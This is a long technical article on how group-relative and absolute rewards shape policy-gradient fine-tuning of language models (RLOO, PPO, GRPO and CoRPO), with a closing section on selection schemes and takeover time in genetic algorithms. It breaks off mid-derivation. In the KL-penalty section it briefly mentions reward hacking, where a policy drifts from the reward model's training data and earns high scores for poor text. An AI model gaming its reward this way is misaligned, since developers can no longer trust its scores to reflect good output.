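# Relative and absolute reward signals in the fine-tuning of language models

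## How a reward becomes a change in the model

Developers use reinforcement learning, among other methods, to fine-tune a language model after its initial training on text. The model generates responses to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make well-scored responses more likely and badly scored ones less likely. How much a response's probability changes can depend on its score alone (an absolute signal) or on how its score compares with those of other responses to the same prompt (a relative signal). Many of the openly documented training recipes of 2026 use relative signals. Developers adopted them largely to save memory and computation, and researchers only later began to study their side effects on what the model learns.

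A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling procedure draws one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. This distribution over responses is the policy. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different responses, and the $G$ responses that a training run samples for one prompt and scores together form a group. This setting is simpler than the games and robots for which researchers built most of the algorithms below. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a response usually gets one reward for the whole text and does not influence which prompt comes next.

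### Where the reward comes from

For some tasks, the reward can come from a verifier, which is a rule or program that marks a response right (1) or wrong (0). For example, a verifier can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. A reward of 0 means that the verifier marked the response wrong, whatever the prompt.

No such program exists for judging whether a summary is good or a piece of advice is tactful. There, developers usually train a reward model: a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a human (or another AI) preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices:

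$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, which depends on the scores only through the gap $\Delta$. Scores of 7.1 and 6.3 for two responses to one prompt therefore express the same preference, about 69 to 31, as scores of −2.0 and −2.8 for two responses to another. *Poolwise* (2026) proves more generally that adding any quantity $c(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt leaves the training loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking within the prompt unchanged. The data thus determine the differences between scores for a prompt but not their zero point. A score of 7.1 could mean that the response is excellent, or that the reward model scores every response to that prompt around 7. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence*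 (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

This results from how people collect the data, and they could collect it differently. *Poolwise* notes that if annotators rate responses on a scale and the reward model learns to predict the ratings, the loss does penalize a shift away from the prompt's rated level. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and argues that comparing responses across prompts can improve the annotations. Such comparisons would also tie the levels of different prompts together, because $c(x)$ no longer cancels when the two responses answer different prompts. Some developers have moved away from this kind of reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the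 conventional scalar reward model for its V4 models and trained the policy itself to grade responses with the help of written rubrics.

### From reward to gradient

Whatever its source, the reward has to become a change in $\theta$. The quantity to increase is the expected reward, and its gradient takes two lines:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

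The second line uses only the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. It turns a sum over all possible texts, which is too large to compute, into an average that sampling can estimate. Each training step samples a response, scores it, and moves the parameters by a step size $\eta$ times the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. This is the policy gradient, and its plain form is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992. The derivation doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the reward can come from a program that returns 0 or 1 as well as from a neural network.

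The plain form is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a policy has only two possible responses, each with probability ½ and with rewards of 11 and 10. Increasing its one parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The gradient of the log-probability is +½ for the first response and −½ for the second, so sampling the first gives an update of +5.5 and sampling the second gives −5. The average is +0.25, which is the true gradient. Each update is about twenty times larger than this average, and half of the updates point in the wrong direction.

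Now subtract 10.5 from both rewards. The first response gives ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second gives −½ × −0.5 = 0.25. The noise is gone and the average has not moved. The number 10.5 is a baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage, the signed weight with which an update raises or lowers a response's probability. A baseline $b$ does not disturb the average because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0,$$

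which holds for any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response. It may depend on the prompt, and it should. With a Bradley–Terry reward model the level of the scores is arbitrary from prompt to prompt, and without a baseline that arbitrary level goes straight into the size of the updates.

### Three baselines

The ideal baseline is close to the average reward that the current policy earns on the prompt. Nobody knows this average in advance, and the main algorithms estimate it in different ways.

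Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard choice in training on human preferences, learns the estimate with a second network, called the value function or critic. The critic reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward to come. It is trained alongside the policy, by regression on the rewards received. Because the critic makes a prediction at every token, PPO can give different tokens of one response different credit. However, it requires an extra network about as large as the policy. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model, and a frozen reference copy, explained below.

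Their own proposal was to drop the critic. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an estimator that Kool and colleagues had introduced in 2019, samples several responses to the prompt and uses the mean reward of the *others* as the baseline for each one:

$$A_i = r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j .$$

The response's own reward is not in its baseline, so the argument above applies exactly. Ahmadian and colleagues supported the change with experiments on Llama and Pythia models. Plain REINFORCE, which uses no group, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO also outperformed PPO. When they made PPO rely more heavily on the critic's intermediate predictions, the final reward fell steadily. They argue that critics are useful when training starts from a random policy and the updates are noisy. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations, so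 there is less noise to remove.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes the mean of the whole group, the response itself included, and in its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r)} .$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\operatorname{std}(r)$ is their standard deviation. Every token of the response gets the same $A_i$. Including a response's own reward in its baseline changes only the scale of the advantage, despite the apparent breach of the rule. Lambert shows that multiplying the mean-centred reward by $G/(G-1)$ gives the RLOO advantage exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation, by contrast, changes how much weight one prompt gets relative to another. The arithmetic below is for a group of four responses, of which a verifier accepts one.

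| Response | Reward | Mean-centred | RLOO | GRPO, original form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Each wrong one | 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

A group baseline adjusts to the difficulty of the problem. One success among four on a hard problem gets a large positive advantage, while a success on a problem that the policy nearly always solves gets almost none, before any division by the group's standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, points out that when all the responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens whenever a problem is far too easy or far too hard for the current policy.

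### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Two further devices limit how far training can move the policy. One is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

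with $\beta$ setting the price. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it saw in training, and a policy that wanders off can collect high scores for poor text, which is one form of reward hacking. Ahmadian and colleagues report that without the penalty the policy loses coherence.

The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, use as their point of comparison:

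$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If one response scores $\Delta$ higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ relative to the reference model, regardless of any third response. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the probabilities, because the constant cancels when they are scaled to sum to one. The missing zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward model therefore does not harm the objective. It affects only the noise during training, and a baseline corrects for this.

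PPO and RLOO usually subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, so it does not affect the comparison within the group. Many developers have dropped the penalty where a verifier supplies the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that it is unnecessary there because a rule for checking answers stays reliable when the policy changes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, was trained without the penalty because the reference model did not fit on the two graphics processors available.

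The other device is clipping, which PPO and GRPO use when several updates reuse one batch of responses. They stop pushing a token's probability in the direction the advantage favours once it has moved more than a set fraction that way from its value at sampling time. Clipping seems to do little in fine-tuning on preferences, where Ahmadian and colleagues saw it take effect less than 5% of the time.

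### The spread of group baselines

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The report argues against using a critic because it takes a lot of memory and computation, and because it is hard to train: the reward arrives only at the last token, but the critic has to be accurate at every token. The report also argues that reward models are trained on comparisons between responses to the same question, so it is natural to use their scores to compare responses within a group. The training run sampled 64 responses for each of about 144,000 questions, with $\beta=0.04$, and raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. The report has no PPO run of the 7-billion-parameter model for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the group baseline caused the gain.

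GRPO became popular through DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with it and released in January 2025. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how related methods multiplied rapidly after that release. It also shows that the technical change was small, since GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and reference model and changes only how it computes the advantage. A team with a working PPO system could switch to GRPO by removing the value network.

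By 2026 GRPO was used well beyond mathematics. *CRAFT* (2026), which is about mobile phone networks, calls it the de facto choice for training models to reason. *DeepSeek-V4* reports training specialist models with GRPO, then merging more than ten of them into the final model by distillation. Other developers still compare responses within a group but change the details. Kimi K2, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses the mean reward of a prompt's responses as its baseline, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), and *Aryabhata 2* subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Two newer algorithms that Lambert covers, GSPO and CISPO, change the clipping but keep the group-relative advantage. All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. The companies with the strongest models mostly do not, so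 how they compute advantages is not publicly known.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, attribute the critic's poor reputation to unstable training recipes. With a more careful recipe, a critic using one response per prompt matched or exceeded a group-based baseline on mathematical reasoning, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. If this result holds at larger scale, sampling a group of responses will no longer be the obvious way to save effort, and the choice between the two methods will have to depend on how each affects the policy.

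Suppose a response earns a reward of 0.6. A critic that expects 0.5 on this prompt gives it an advantage of +0.1, regardless of what else the policy wrote. In a group of four where the other three responses earned 0.2 each, mean-centring gives it +0.3. If the other three had earned 0.9 each, it would have received −0.225, and the update would have made the same response less likely. Averaged over all the groups the policy could have produced, these differences cancel, and mean-centring gives the ordinary policy gradient scaled by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size. This is no longer guaranteed if the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation or replaces the rewards with their ranks, because neither operation is equivalent to subtracting a baseline. Vojnovic and Yun point out that in a group of two, GRPO's division leaves only +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse,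 however small the gap between their rewards. The remaining question is how the trained policy changes when the credit for a response depends on the other responses sampled with it.

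## What each kind of signal keeps and discards

Computing advantages from a group of rewards discards some of the information in the rewards. Changing every reward in the group by the same rule and recomputing the advantages shows what is lost. If the advantages stay the same, they carry no information about whatever the rule changed. The table orders the common signals by this test, starting with the one that keeps the most information.

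| Signal | Computation | Changes to the rewards that it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | $r_i$ | None |
| Mean-centred reward | $r_i-\bar r$ | Adding a constant |
| Standardized reward | $(r_i-\bar r)/\operatorname{std}(r)$ | Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive constant |
| Rank or win rate | Position of $r_i$ in the group's order | Anything that preserves the order |
| Sign in a pair | +1 for the better response, −1 for the worse | Anything that preserves the order |

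### Two groups with the same standardized rewards

Suppose a reward model gives four responses to one prompt the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 (group A), and four responses to another prompt the scores 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.518 (group B). Group A has a clear winner, while the responses in group B are practically equal. The standard deviations are 0.707 and 0.00707.

| Signal | Group A | Group B |
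|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 1.2 | −0.006, −0.004, −0.002, 0.012 |
| Standardized | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 |
| Win rate | 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 |

Each score in group B is the matching score in group A times 0.01, plus 0.498, and standardization removes both the scaling and the shift. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores imply that people would prefer the best response to the runner-up about 80% of the time in group A and 50.3% of the time in group B. Mean-centring keeps the difference in scale, so the best response's advantage is a hundred times as large in group A as in group B.

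The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so mean-centring removes only a meaningless offset. Standardization also removes the strength of the preference, which the data determined, but it makes the size of updates predictable.

Ranking discards more information than standardization does. If the top score in group A drops from 2.0 to 0.7, the ranks stay the same, but the standardized rewards become −1.43, −0.39, 0.65 and 1.17. The response that scored 0.6 moves from below the group's mean to above it, so its standardized advantage changes from negative to positive. Its win rate is ⅔ in both cases, so an advantage computed as the win rate minus ½ would raise its probability both times. Switching from rewards to ranks can therefore change the direction of an update as well as its size.

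With a verifier, these distinctions almost disappear because the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. In a group of four, a standardized reward of 1.73 can only mean that one response was right and three were wrong. But a group-relative signal still can't distinguish a group in which every response was right from one in which every response was wrong, since every advantage is zero in both.

### Mean-centring follows the absolute reward on average

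The influence of the other responses on a mean-centred advantage averages out, as a short proof shows. Write $s_i=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ for the gradient that response $i$ contributes. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i s_i]=\nabla J,\qquad \mathbb{E}[r_j s_i]=\mathbb{E}[r_j]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i]=0\quad\text{for } j\neq i.$$

The equation on the left is the policy gradient. The one on the right holds because the sampler draws the responses independently, $r_j$ depends only on $y_j$, and $s_i$ averages to zero. The group mean $\bar r$ contains $r_i$ with weight $1/G$, and all its other terms drop out:

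$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-\bar r)\,s_i\big]=\nabla J-\frac{1}{G}\nabla J=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla J .$$

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) calls this estimator biased because the baseline includes the response's own reward. The bias only scales the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size. This factor is 0.5 for groups of two, 0.875 for groups of eight and 0.984 for groups of 64. If every prompt has the same group size, the scaling is equivalent to a smaller step size. If the loss also contains a KL penalty, the penalty becomes stronger relative to the reward term by a factor of $G/(G-1)$.

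The proof fails when a response's reward depends on the other responses in the group, as with a bonus for being different from them. It also requires that the responses come from the current policy. If they come from an older policy $\mu$ and the update doesn't correct for that, subtracting a baseline $b$ adds $b\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to the average update, so a positive baseline pushes the policy away from $\mu$ and a negative one pulls it closer. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives the pull for negative baselines, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) also concludes that the baseline can no longer be chosen freely in this setting. Weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one restores the proof, at least until clipping takes effect.

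Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They agree that mean-centring is unbiased over all groups, but argue that it is biased over the groups that are not silent. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, a correct response is 0.9 better than the policy's average. But in groups of four, its advantage cannot exceed 0.75, because any group that contains it has a mean reward of at least 0.25. In general, correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty.

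But this doesn't make the updates from hard prompts too weak. The whole average gradient for this prompt comes from the 34% of groups that are not silent, so the gradients from those groups average about 2.2 times the true gradient. Yang and colleagues improved results on five mathematics benchmarks by reweighting advantages according to difficulty. The gain might come mostly from the extra weight on hard problems rather than from removing a bias.

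Two baselines that give the same average update can produce different policies, because each update determines what the policy samples next. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed this on a problem with three actions and rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. It compared two baselines, one above the least noisy baseline and the other equally far below it, so the updates were equally noisy. All 15 runs with the high baseline found the best action, while some runs with the low baseline settled permanently on the second-best. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, whereas a high baseline makes it more likely to try something else.

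This is a practical argument against raw rewards, because if a reward model scores every response to a prompt around 7, training pushes up the probability of every sampled response, good or bad. The experiment used natural policy gradient, which takes much larger steps for unlikely actions than the methods used on language models, but Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour with the ordinary policy gradient. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also finds that, for natural policy gradient, a baseline equal to the expected reward helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, rather than less noisy.

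### Dividing by the standard deviation

The proof no longer holds once the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, because the standard deviation depends on all the sampled rewards. How much this matters depends on the kind of reward.

For right-or-wrong rewards, standardization changes the size of the average update for a single prompt but not its direction. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that among groups with a given number of correct responses, the average mean-centred update points along the gradient of the success probability. A group's standard deviation depends only on that number, so dividing by it multiplies each of these averages by a positive constant. Their sum therefore still points along the gradient.

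For graded rewards, standardizing within groups can change the direction of the average update. *GradAlign* gives an example in which a policy has three equally likely responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Each response has one adjustable parameter, and raising it makes that response more likely. The true gradient is proportional to (−4, −1, 5), so the middle response loses probability because its reward of 1 is below the average of 4/3. When rewards are standardized in groups of two, only their order matters. The middle response has the higher reward in a pair as often as it has the lower one, so the average update is proportional to (−2, 0, 2).

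If the probabilities in the example change slightly, to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the average reward is 1.2 and the true gradient still lowers the middle response's probability. Standardized pairs now raise it, because that response is paired with the worst one more often than with the best. The expected reward still goes up, but for a while the policy becomes more likely to produce a below-average response.

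Larger groups reduce this distortion. *ResT* (2025) shows that dividing by the true standard deviation $\sigma$ of the policy's rewards, instead of a group's estimate of it, gives exactly $\nabla J/\sigma$ on average, and that the error from using a finite group of size $G$ shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. With two responses per prompt, standardization reduces the rewards to a ranking, but with 64 it therefore has little effect on the direction of the update for any one prompt unless the rewards are very uneven.

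Larger groups don't help rank-based advantages in the same way. As the group grows, a response's win rate approaches the probability that it beats a fresh sample from the policy. This probability doesn't measure the margin by which the response wins, and it falls as the policy improves even if the response and its reward stay the same. Whether this hurts in practice has to be judged from the training experiments with ranks.

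### Where GRPO comes to rest

Vojnovic and Yun ask which policy GRPO would eventually produce. They look for stationary policies, meaning policies that GRPO would leave unchanged when it samples its groups from them. They omit clipping because it has no effect when the old and new policies are the same.

Their analysis starts with what GRPO rewards at the two extremes of group size. In groups of two, where only the sign of the reward difference counts, the quantity to maximize is the probability that a response from the new policy beats one from the old policy, minus the probability that it loses. This is the same preference term as in Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a method that looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons. As the group grows, the quantity approaches

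$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[r]}{\sigma(\pi_{\text{old}})},$$

the improvement in expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the old policy's rewards. As the policy concentrates on fewer responses, this standard deviation shrinks and the reward term grows. The KL penalty keeps its nominal price $\beta$, but its effective price falls to $\beta\sigma$.

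At any group size, a stationary policy satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-a(y)/\beta}$$

for every response it still produces. Here $a(y)$ is the average standardized advantage of $y$ when the rest of its group comes from $\pi$ itself. In the standard objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, the corresponding factor $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ contains only the response's own reward, while $a(y)$ depends on everything else the policy might write.

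For a prompt with two possible answers and fixed rewards, Vojnovic and Yun solve the equation. In groups of two, the better answer ends up with probability

$$\pi(\text{better})=\tfrac12\Big(1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{better})}\Big).$$

This formula depends only on which answer has the higher reward, not on how large the rewards are. The table shows the results for $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath* and the default in a widely used training library. The reward gaps are between the best and second-best responses in groups A and B.

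| Reference probability of the better answer | Reward gap | Standard objective | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.4 | nearly 1 | 0.980 | 0.9996 |
| 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.587 | 0.980 | 0.9996 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | nearly 1 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.960 | 0.998 |

The last row shows the difference most clearly. The reference model gives the better answer a probability of 1%, and that answer scores 0.014 higher than the other. The standard objective raises its probability to 1.4%, while GRPO raises it to at least 96%. Noise in the rewards would make this difference smaller. If the better answer doesn't always get the higher score, $\beta$ in the formula becomes $\beta/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that the better answer wins a comparison minus the probability that it loses.

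Vojnovic and Yun also separate the effects of GRPO's penalty term and its division by the standard deviation. The penalty term estimates the KL divergence, but at a stationary policy its gradient is that of the divergence with the two policies swapped, which produces the unusual fraction. Replacing the penalty with the ordinary KL divergence brings back the exponential, but with the group-relative advantage in the exponent. In groups of two, the odds of the better answer then grow by a factor of $e^{25}$, however small the gap. Removing the division by the standard deviation as well brings back the standard objective, so the division makes the size of the gap irrelevant.

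*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds a similar dependence on the policy by analyzing GRPO across successive rounds of training with right-or-wrong rewards. Each new policy is an exponential reweighting of the reference model, and the weights for right and wrong answers depend on the previous policy's success rate.

These results describe where training would end if it ran long enough and could adjust the probabilities for each prompt separately. Real runs often stop well before that. Many developers train without the penalty, in which case both objectives are highest when all the probability is on the best response, however small its lead. The objectives then differ only in training speed, because GRPO with standardization moves just as fast for a tiny gap as for a large one.

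### The best of a bad group

Unless all the rewards in a group are equal, a relative signal gives the highest-reward response a positive advantage, even if every response in the group is bad.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports failed responses getting positive advantages while an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to judge which of two candidate solutions is correct. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for picking the right candidate and −1 or −2 for failing to. In one example, the model rated the wrong candidate higher and received −1. The group's mean was −1.125, so this failure got an advantage of +0.125. Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would produce that mean, and training on such a group would make all seven of the answers that received −1 more likely. Standardization would increase their advantage to +0.38. In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of the responses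 were failures with a positive advantage.

Mean-centring alone can cause this, as the example shows, even though it follows the absolute reward on average. Sometimes the group is an unlucky sample from a policy that usually does better on this prompt, and other groups will make the response less likely again. At other times the policy's average reward on the prompt really is below −1. Making a failure that earns −1 more likely then increases the expected reward, and a critic with a perfect estimate of the average would reinforce it too. This is useful if the difference between −1 and −2 reflects partial progress toward a correct answer, but harmful if the difference is an accident of the scoring. The problem can't arise with a verifier that gives only 0 or 1, because a wrong response never scores above the group's mean.

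Garg and colleagues propose CoRPO, which adds an absolute threshold, the minimum acceptable reward. The baseline is the group mean or this threshold, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0, the failure above gets an advantage of −1 instead of +0.125.

Subtracting a fixed threshold from the reward guarantees that no sampled failure gets a positive advantage, but the policy can still learn to prefer one failure to another. This is because the threshold is a constant baseline, which doesn't change the average update. Take a policy with two equally likely responses that earn −1 and −2, and a single parameter that makes the first more likely as it increases. With a threshold of 0, sampling the first response changes the parameter by −0.5 and sampling the second changes it by +1. The average is +0.25, the same as with a baseline of −1.5. The less bad failure still becomes more likely on average,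 because the penalty on the worse one is larger. To remove this preference, a developer would have to give all failures the same reward.

The threshold changes how much of the learning comes from successes and how much from failures. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards and a baseline $b$, a success gets a weight of $1-b$ and a failure gets $-b$. On average, successes then supply a share $1-b$ of the gradient and failures supply the rest. For a prompt with a success rate of 10%, a baseline of 0.1 means that 90% of the average update comes from successes. A threshold of 0.5 raises the share from failures to half, and a group in which every response is wrong now produces an update. By the logic of Chung and colleagues, this should keep the policy from committing too early. CoRPO's average update differs somewhat from the true gradient, because the sampled rewards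 decide whether the threshold applies.

The measured benefits are small. When Garg and colleagues trained on judging code and tested on judging mathematics, CoRPO's average accuracy was 61.7%, against 60.2% for GRPO without the threshold. When they tested on code, CoRPO was less accurate, at 65.5% against 67.1%. Training on mathematics and testing on code gave 47.2% against 47.0%, which is too close to count as an improvement.

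A threshold also needs a reward with a meaningful zero. The judging task has one, because a response either picks the right candidate or doesn't. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no such zero, so the same threshold could reject every response to one prompt and accept every response to another, even if the responses are equally good.

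## Selection schemes and takeover time in evolutionary computation

The choice between absolute and relative credit is much older in evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that imitate natural selection. By the early 1990s, researchers had formulas for how quickly each kind of credit fills a population with copies of its best member.

The best-known evolutionary algorithm is the genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of $n$ candidate solutions, often strings of bits, and scores each one with a fitness function. In every generation it chooses parents, usually favouring the fitter candidates, and builds $n$ new candidates from them by recombination (joining parts of two parents) and mutation (changing a few parts at random). The new candidates replace the old ones. The selection scheme is the rule that determines which candidates reproduce and, in some algorithms, which die.

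### The main schemes

Fitness-proportionate selection, one of the earliest schemes, draws each parent at random, choosing candidate $i$ with probability $f_i/\sum_j f_j$, where $f_i$ is its fitness. A candidate twice as fit as another therefore gets twice as many copies on average. This requires a fitness scale on which "twice as fit" is meaningful, and the designer often has to invent one. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (Boldi, Bao and colleagues, 2023) converts a program's measured error $e$ into a fitness of $1/(1+e)$. Errors of 0 and 1 become fitness values of 1 and 0.5, while errors of 100 and 101 become almost identical fitness values. Another conversion would have given the same programs different chances of reproducing.

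The other common schemes use only the order of the fitness values:

- Linear ranking, which Baker introduced to genetic algorithms in 1985, sorts the population. The expected number of copies falls in a straight line from $c$ for the best candidate to $2-c$ for the worst, with $c$ between 1 and 2. In exponential ranking, it falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next.
- Tournament selection draws $s$ candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. It repeats this until it has enough parents.
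- Truncation selection discards all but the best fraction $T$ of the population and draws parents from the rest with equal probability.
- Steady-state selection replaces one candidate at a time. In Genitor, which Whitley published in 1989, linear ranking picks the parent, and the offspring takes the place of the worst candidate in the population. Counting $n$ replacements as one generation makes Genitor comparable with the other schemes.

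### From one copy to a full population

Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, compared the takeover times of all these schemes except truncation. Takeover time is the number of generations the best candidate needs to go from a single copy to filling all but one of the $n$ places, with mutation and recombination switched off. Their equations track the expected share of each type and leave out random variation.

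Under proportionate selection, a type's share $P_i$ changes by the ratio of its fitness to the population's average fitness:

$$P_{i,t+1}=P_{i,t}\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f_t}.$$

The average $\bar f_t$ changes every generation, but it is the same for all types, so it cancels from the ratio of any two shares. That ratio simply grows by a factor of $f_i/f_j$ per generation. After $t$ generations, each share is therefore proportional to its initial value times the fitness to the power $t$:

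$$P_{i,t}=\frac{f_i^{\,t}\,P_{i,0}}{\sum_j f_j^{\,t}\,P_{j,0}}.$$

With 256 candidates whose fitness values are evenly spaced up to 1, as in Goldberg and Deb's example $f(x)=x$, the runner-up has a fitness of 255/256, so the ratio of the best candidate's copies to the runner-up's grows by only 0.4% per generation. If each starts with one copy, the ratio takes $\ln 255/\ln(256/255)$, or about 1,416 generations, to reach 255 to 1. Goldberg and Deb's general approximation, $n\ln n-1$, gives 1,419.

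For tournaments, it is easier to follow the candidates that lose. Let $Q_t$ be the share of the population that is worse than the best candidate. A tournament produces a worse candidate only if all $s$ entrants are worse, which happens with probability $Q_t^{\,s}$. On average, then,

$$Q_{t+1}=Q_t^{\,s},\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_t=Q_0^{\,s^t}.$$

At the start $Q_0=1-1/n$, and at takeover $Q_t=1/n$. Putting both into the formula and taking logarithms gives

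$$s^t=\frac{\ln n}{-\ln(1-1/n)}\approx n\ln n,\qquad t^*\approx\frac{\ln n+\ln\ln n}{\ln s}.$$

The approximation uses $-\ln(1-1/n)\approx 1/n$, which is accurate for large populations. For $n=256$, the takeover time is about 10.5 generations with tournaments of two and 3.5 with tournaments of eight. Proportionate selection takes about $n\ln n$ generations, whereas tournaments of size $s$ take only enough generations $t$ for $s^t$ to reach $n\ln n$.

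The table compares the schemes on the same 256 candidates. The truncation row follows because the best candidate's share grows by a factor of $1/T$ until it fills the population.

| Scheme | Growth of the best candidate's share in the first generation | Takeover time in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 2 | 1,419 |
| Linear ranking, $c=2$ | 2 | 10.5 |
| Tournaments of two | 2 | 10.5 |
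| Truncation, best half | 2 | 8 |
| Genitor, $c=1$ | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Tournaments of eight | 8 | 3.5 |
| Genitor, $c=2$ | 7.4 | about 3 |

The gap between 1,419 and 10.5 comes from the small difference between the best candidate and the runner-up. The derivation for tournaments does not use fitness values, because a winner with a 0.4% lead gets as many copies as one with a tenfold lead. Under proportionate selection, a larger lead makes takeover faster. If fitness were a power of $x$ instead of $x$, the takeover time would be inversely proportional to the exponent, and $x^{135}$ would reduce it to about the time that tournaments of two need. Goldberg and Deb consider this one reason practitioners had begun raising fitness to a power.

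The figure of 1,419 also makes proportionate selection look slower than it is. The best candidate's fitness is initially twice the average, so its share doubles in the first generation, as it does in tournaments of two. As weak candidates disappear, the average rises, and the growth factor falls to about 1.1 in the tenth generation and 1.01 in the hundredth. By then the ten best candidates make up about 98% of the population. The remaining 1,300 generations are spent separating candidates whose fitness differs by less than 4%, which would not be worth the wait for many practical problems.

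### Why tournaments of two match linear ranking

The two rows with identical numbers in the table are no coincidence. Let $P$ be the share of the population at or above some level of fitness. Under linear ranking, a candidate a fraction $x$ of the way down the order gets $c-2(c-1)x$ copies on average. Adding these up over the top $P$ gives the next generation's share:

$$P_{t+1}=c\,P_t-(c-1)\,P_t^2 .$$

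Now hold tournaments of two in which the better candidate wins with probability $p$. The winner comes from the top group if both entrants do, or if one does and the better one wins:

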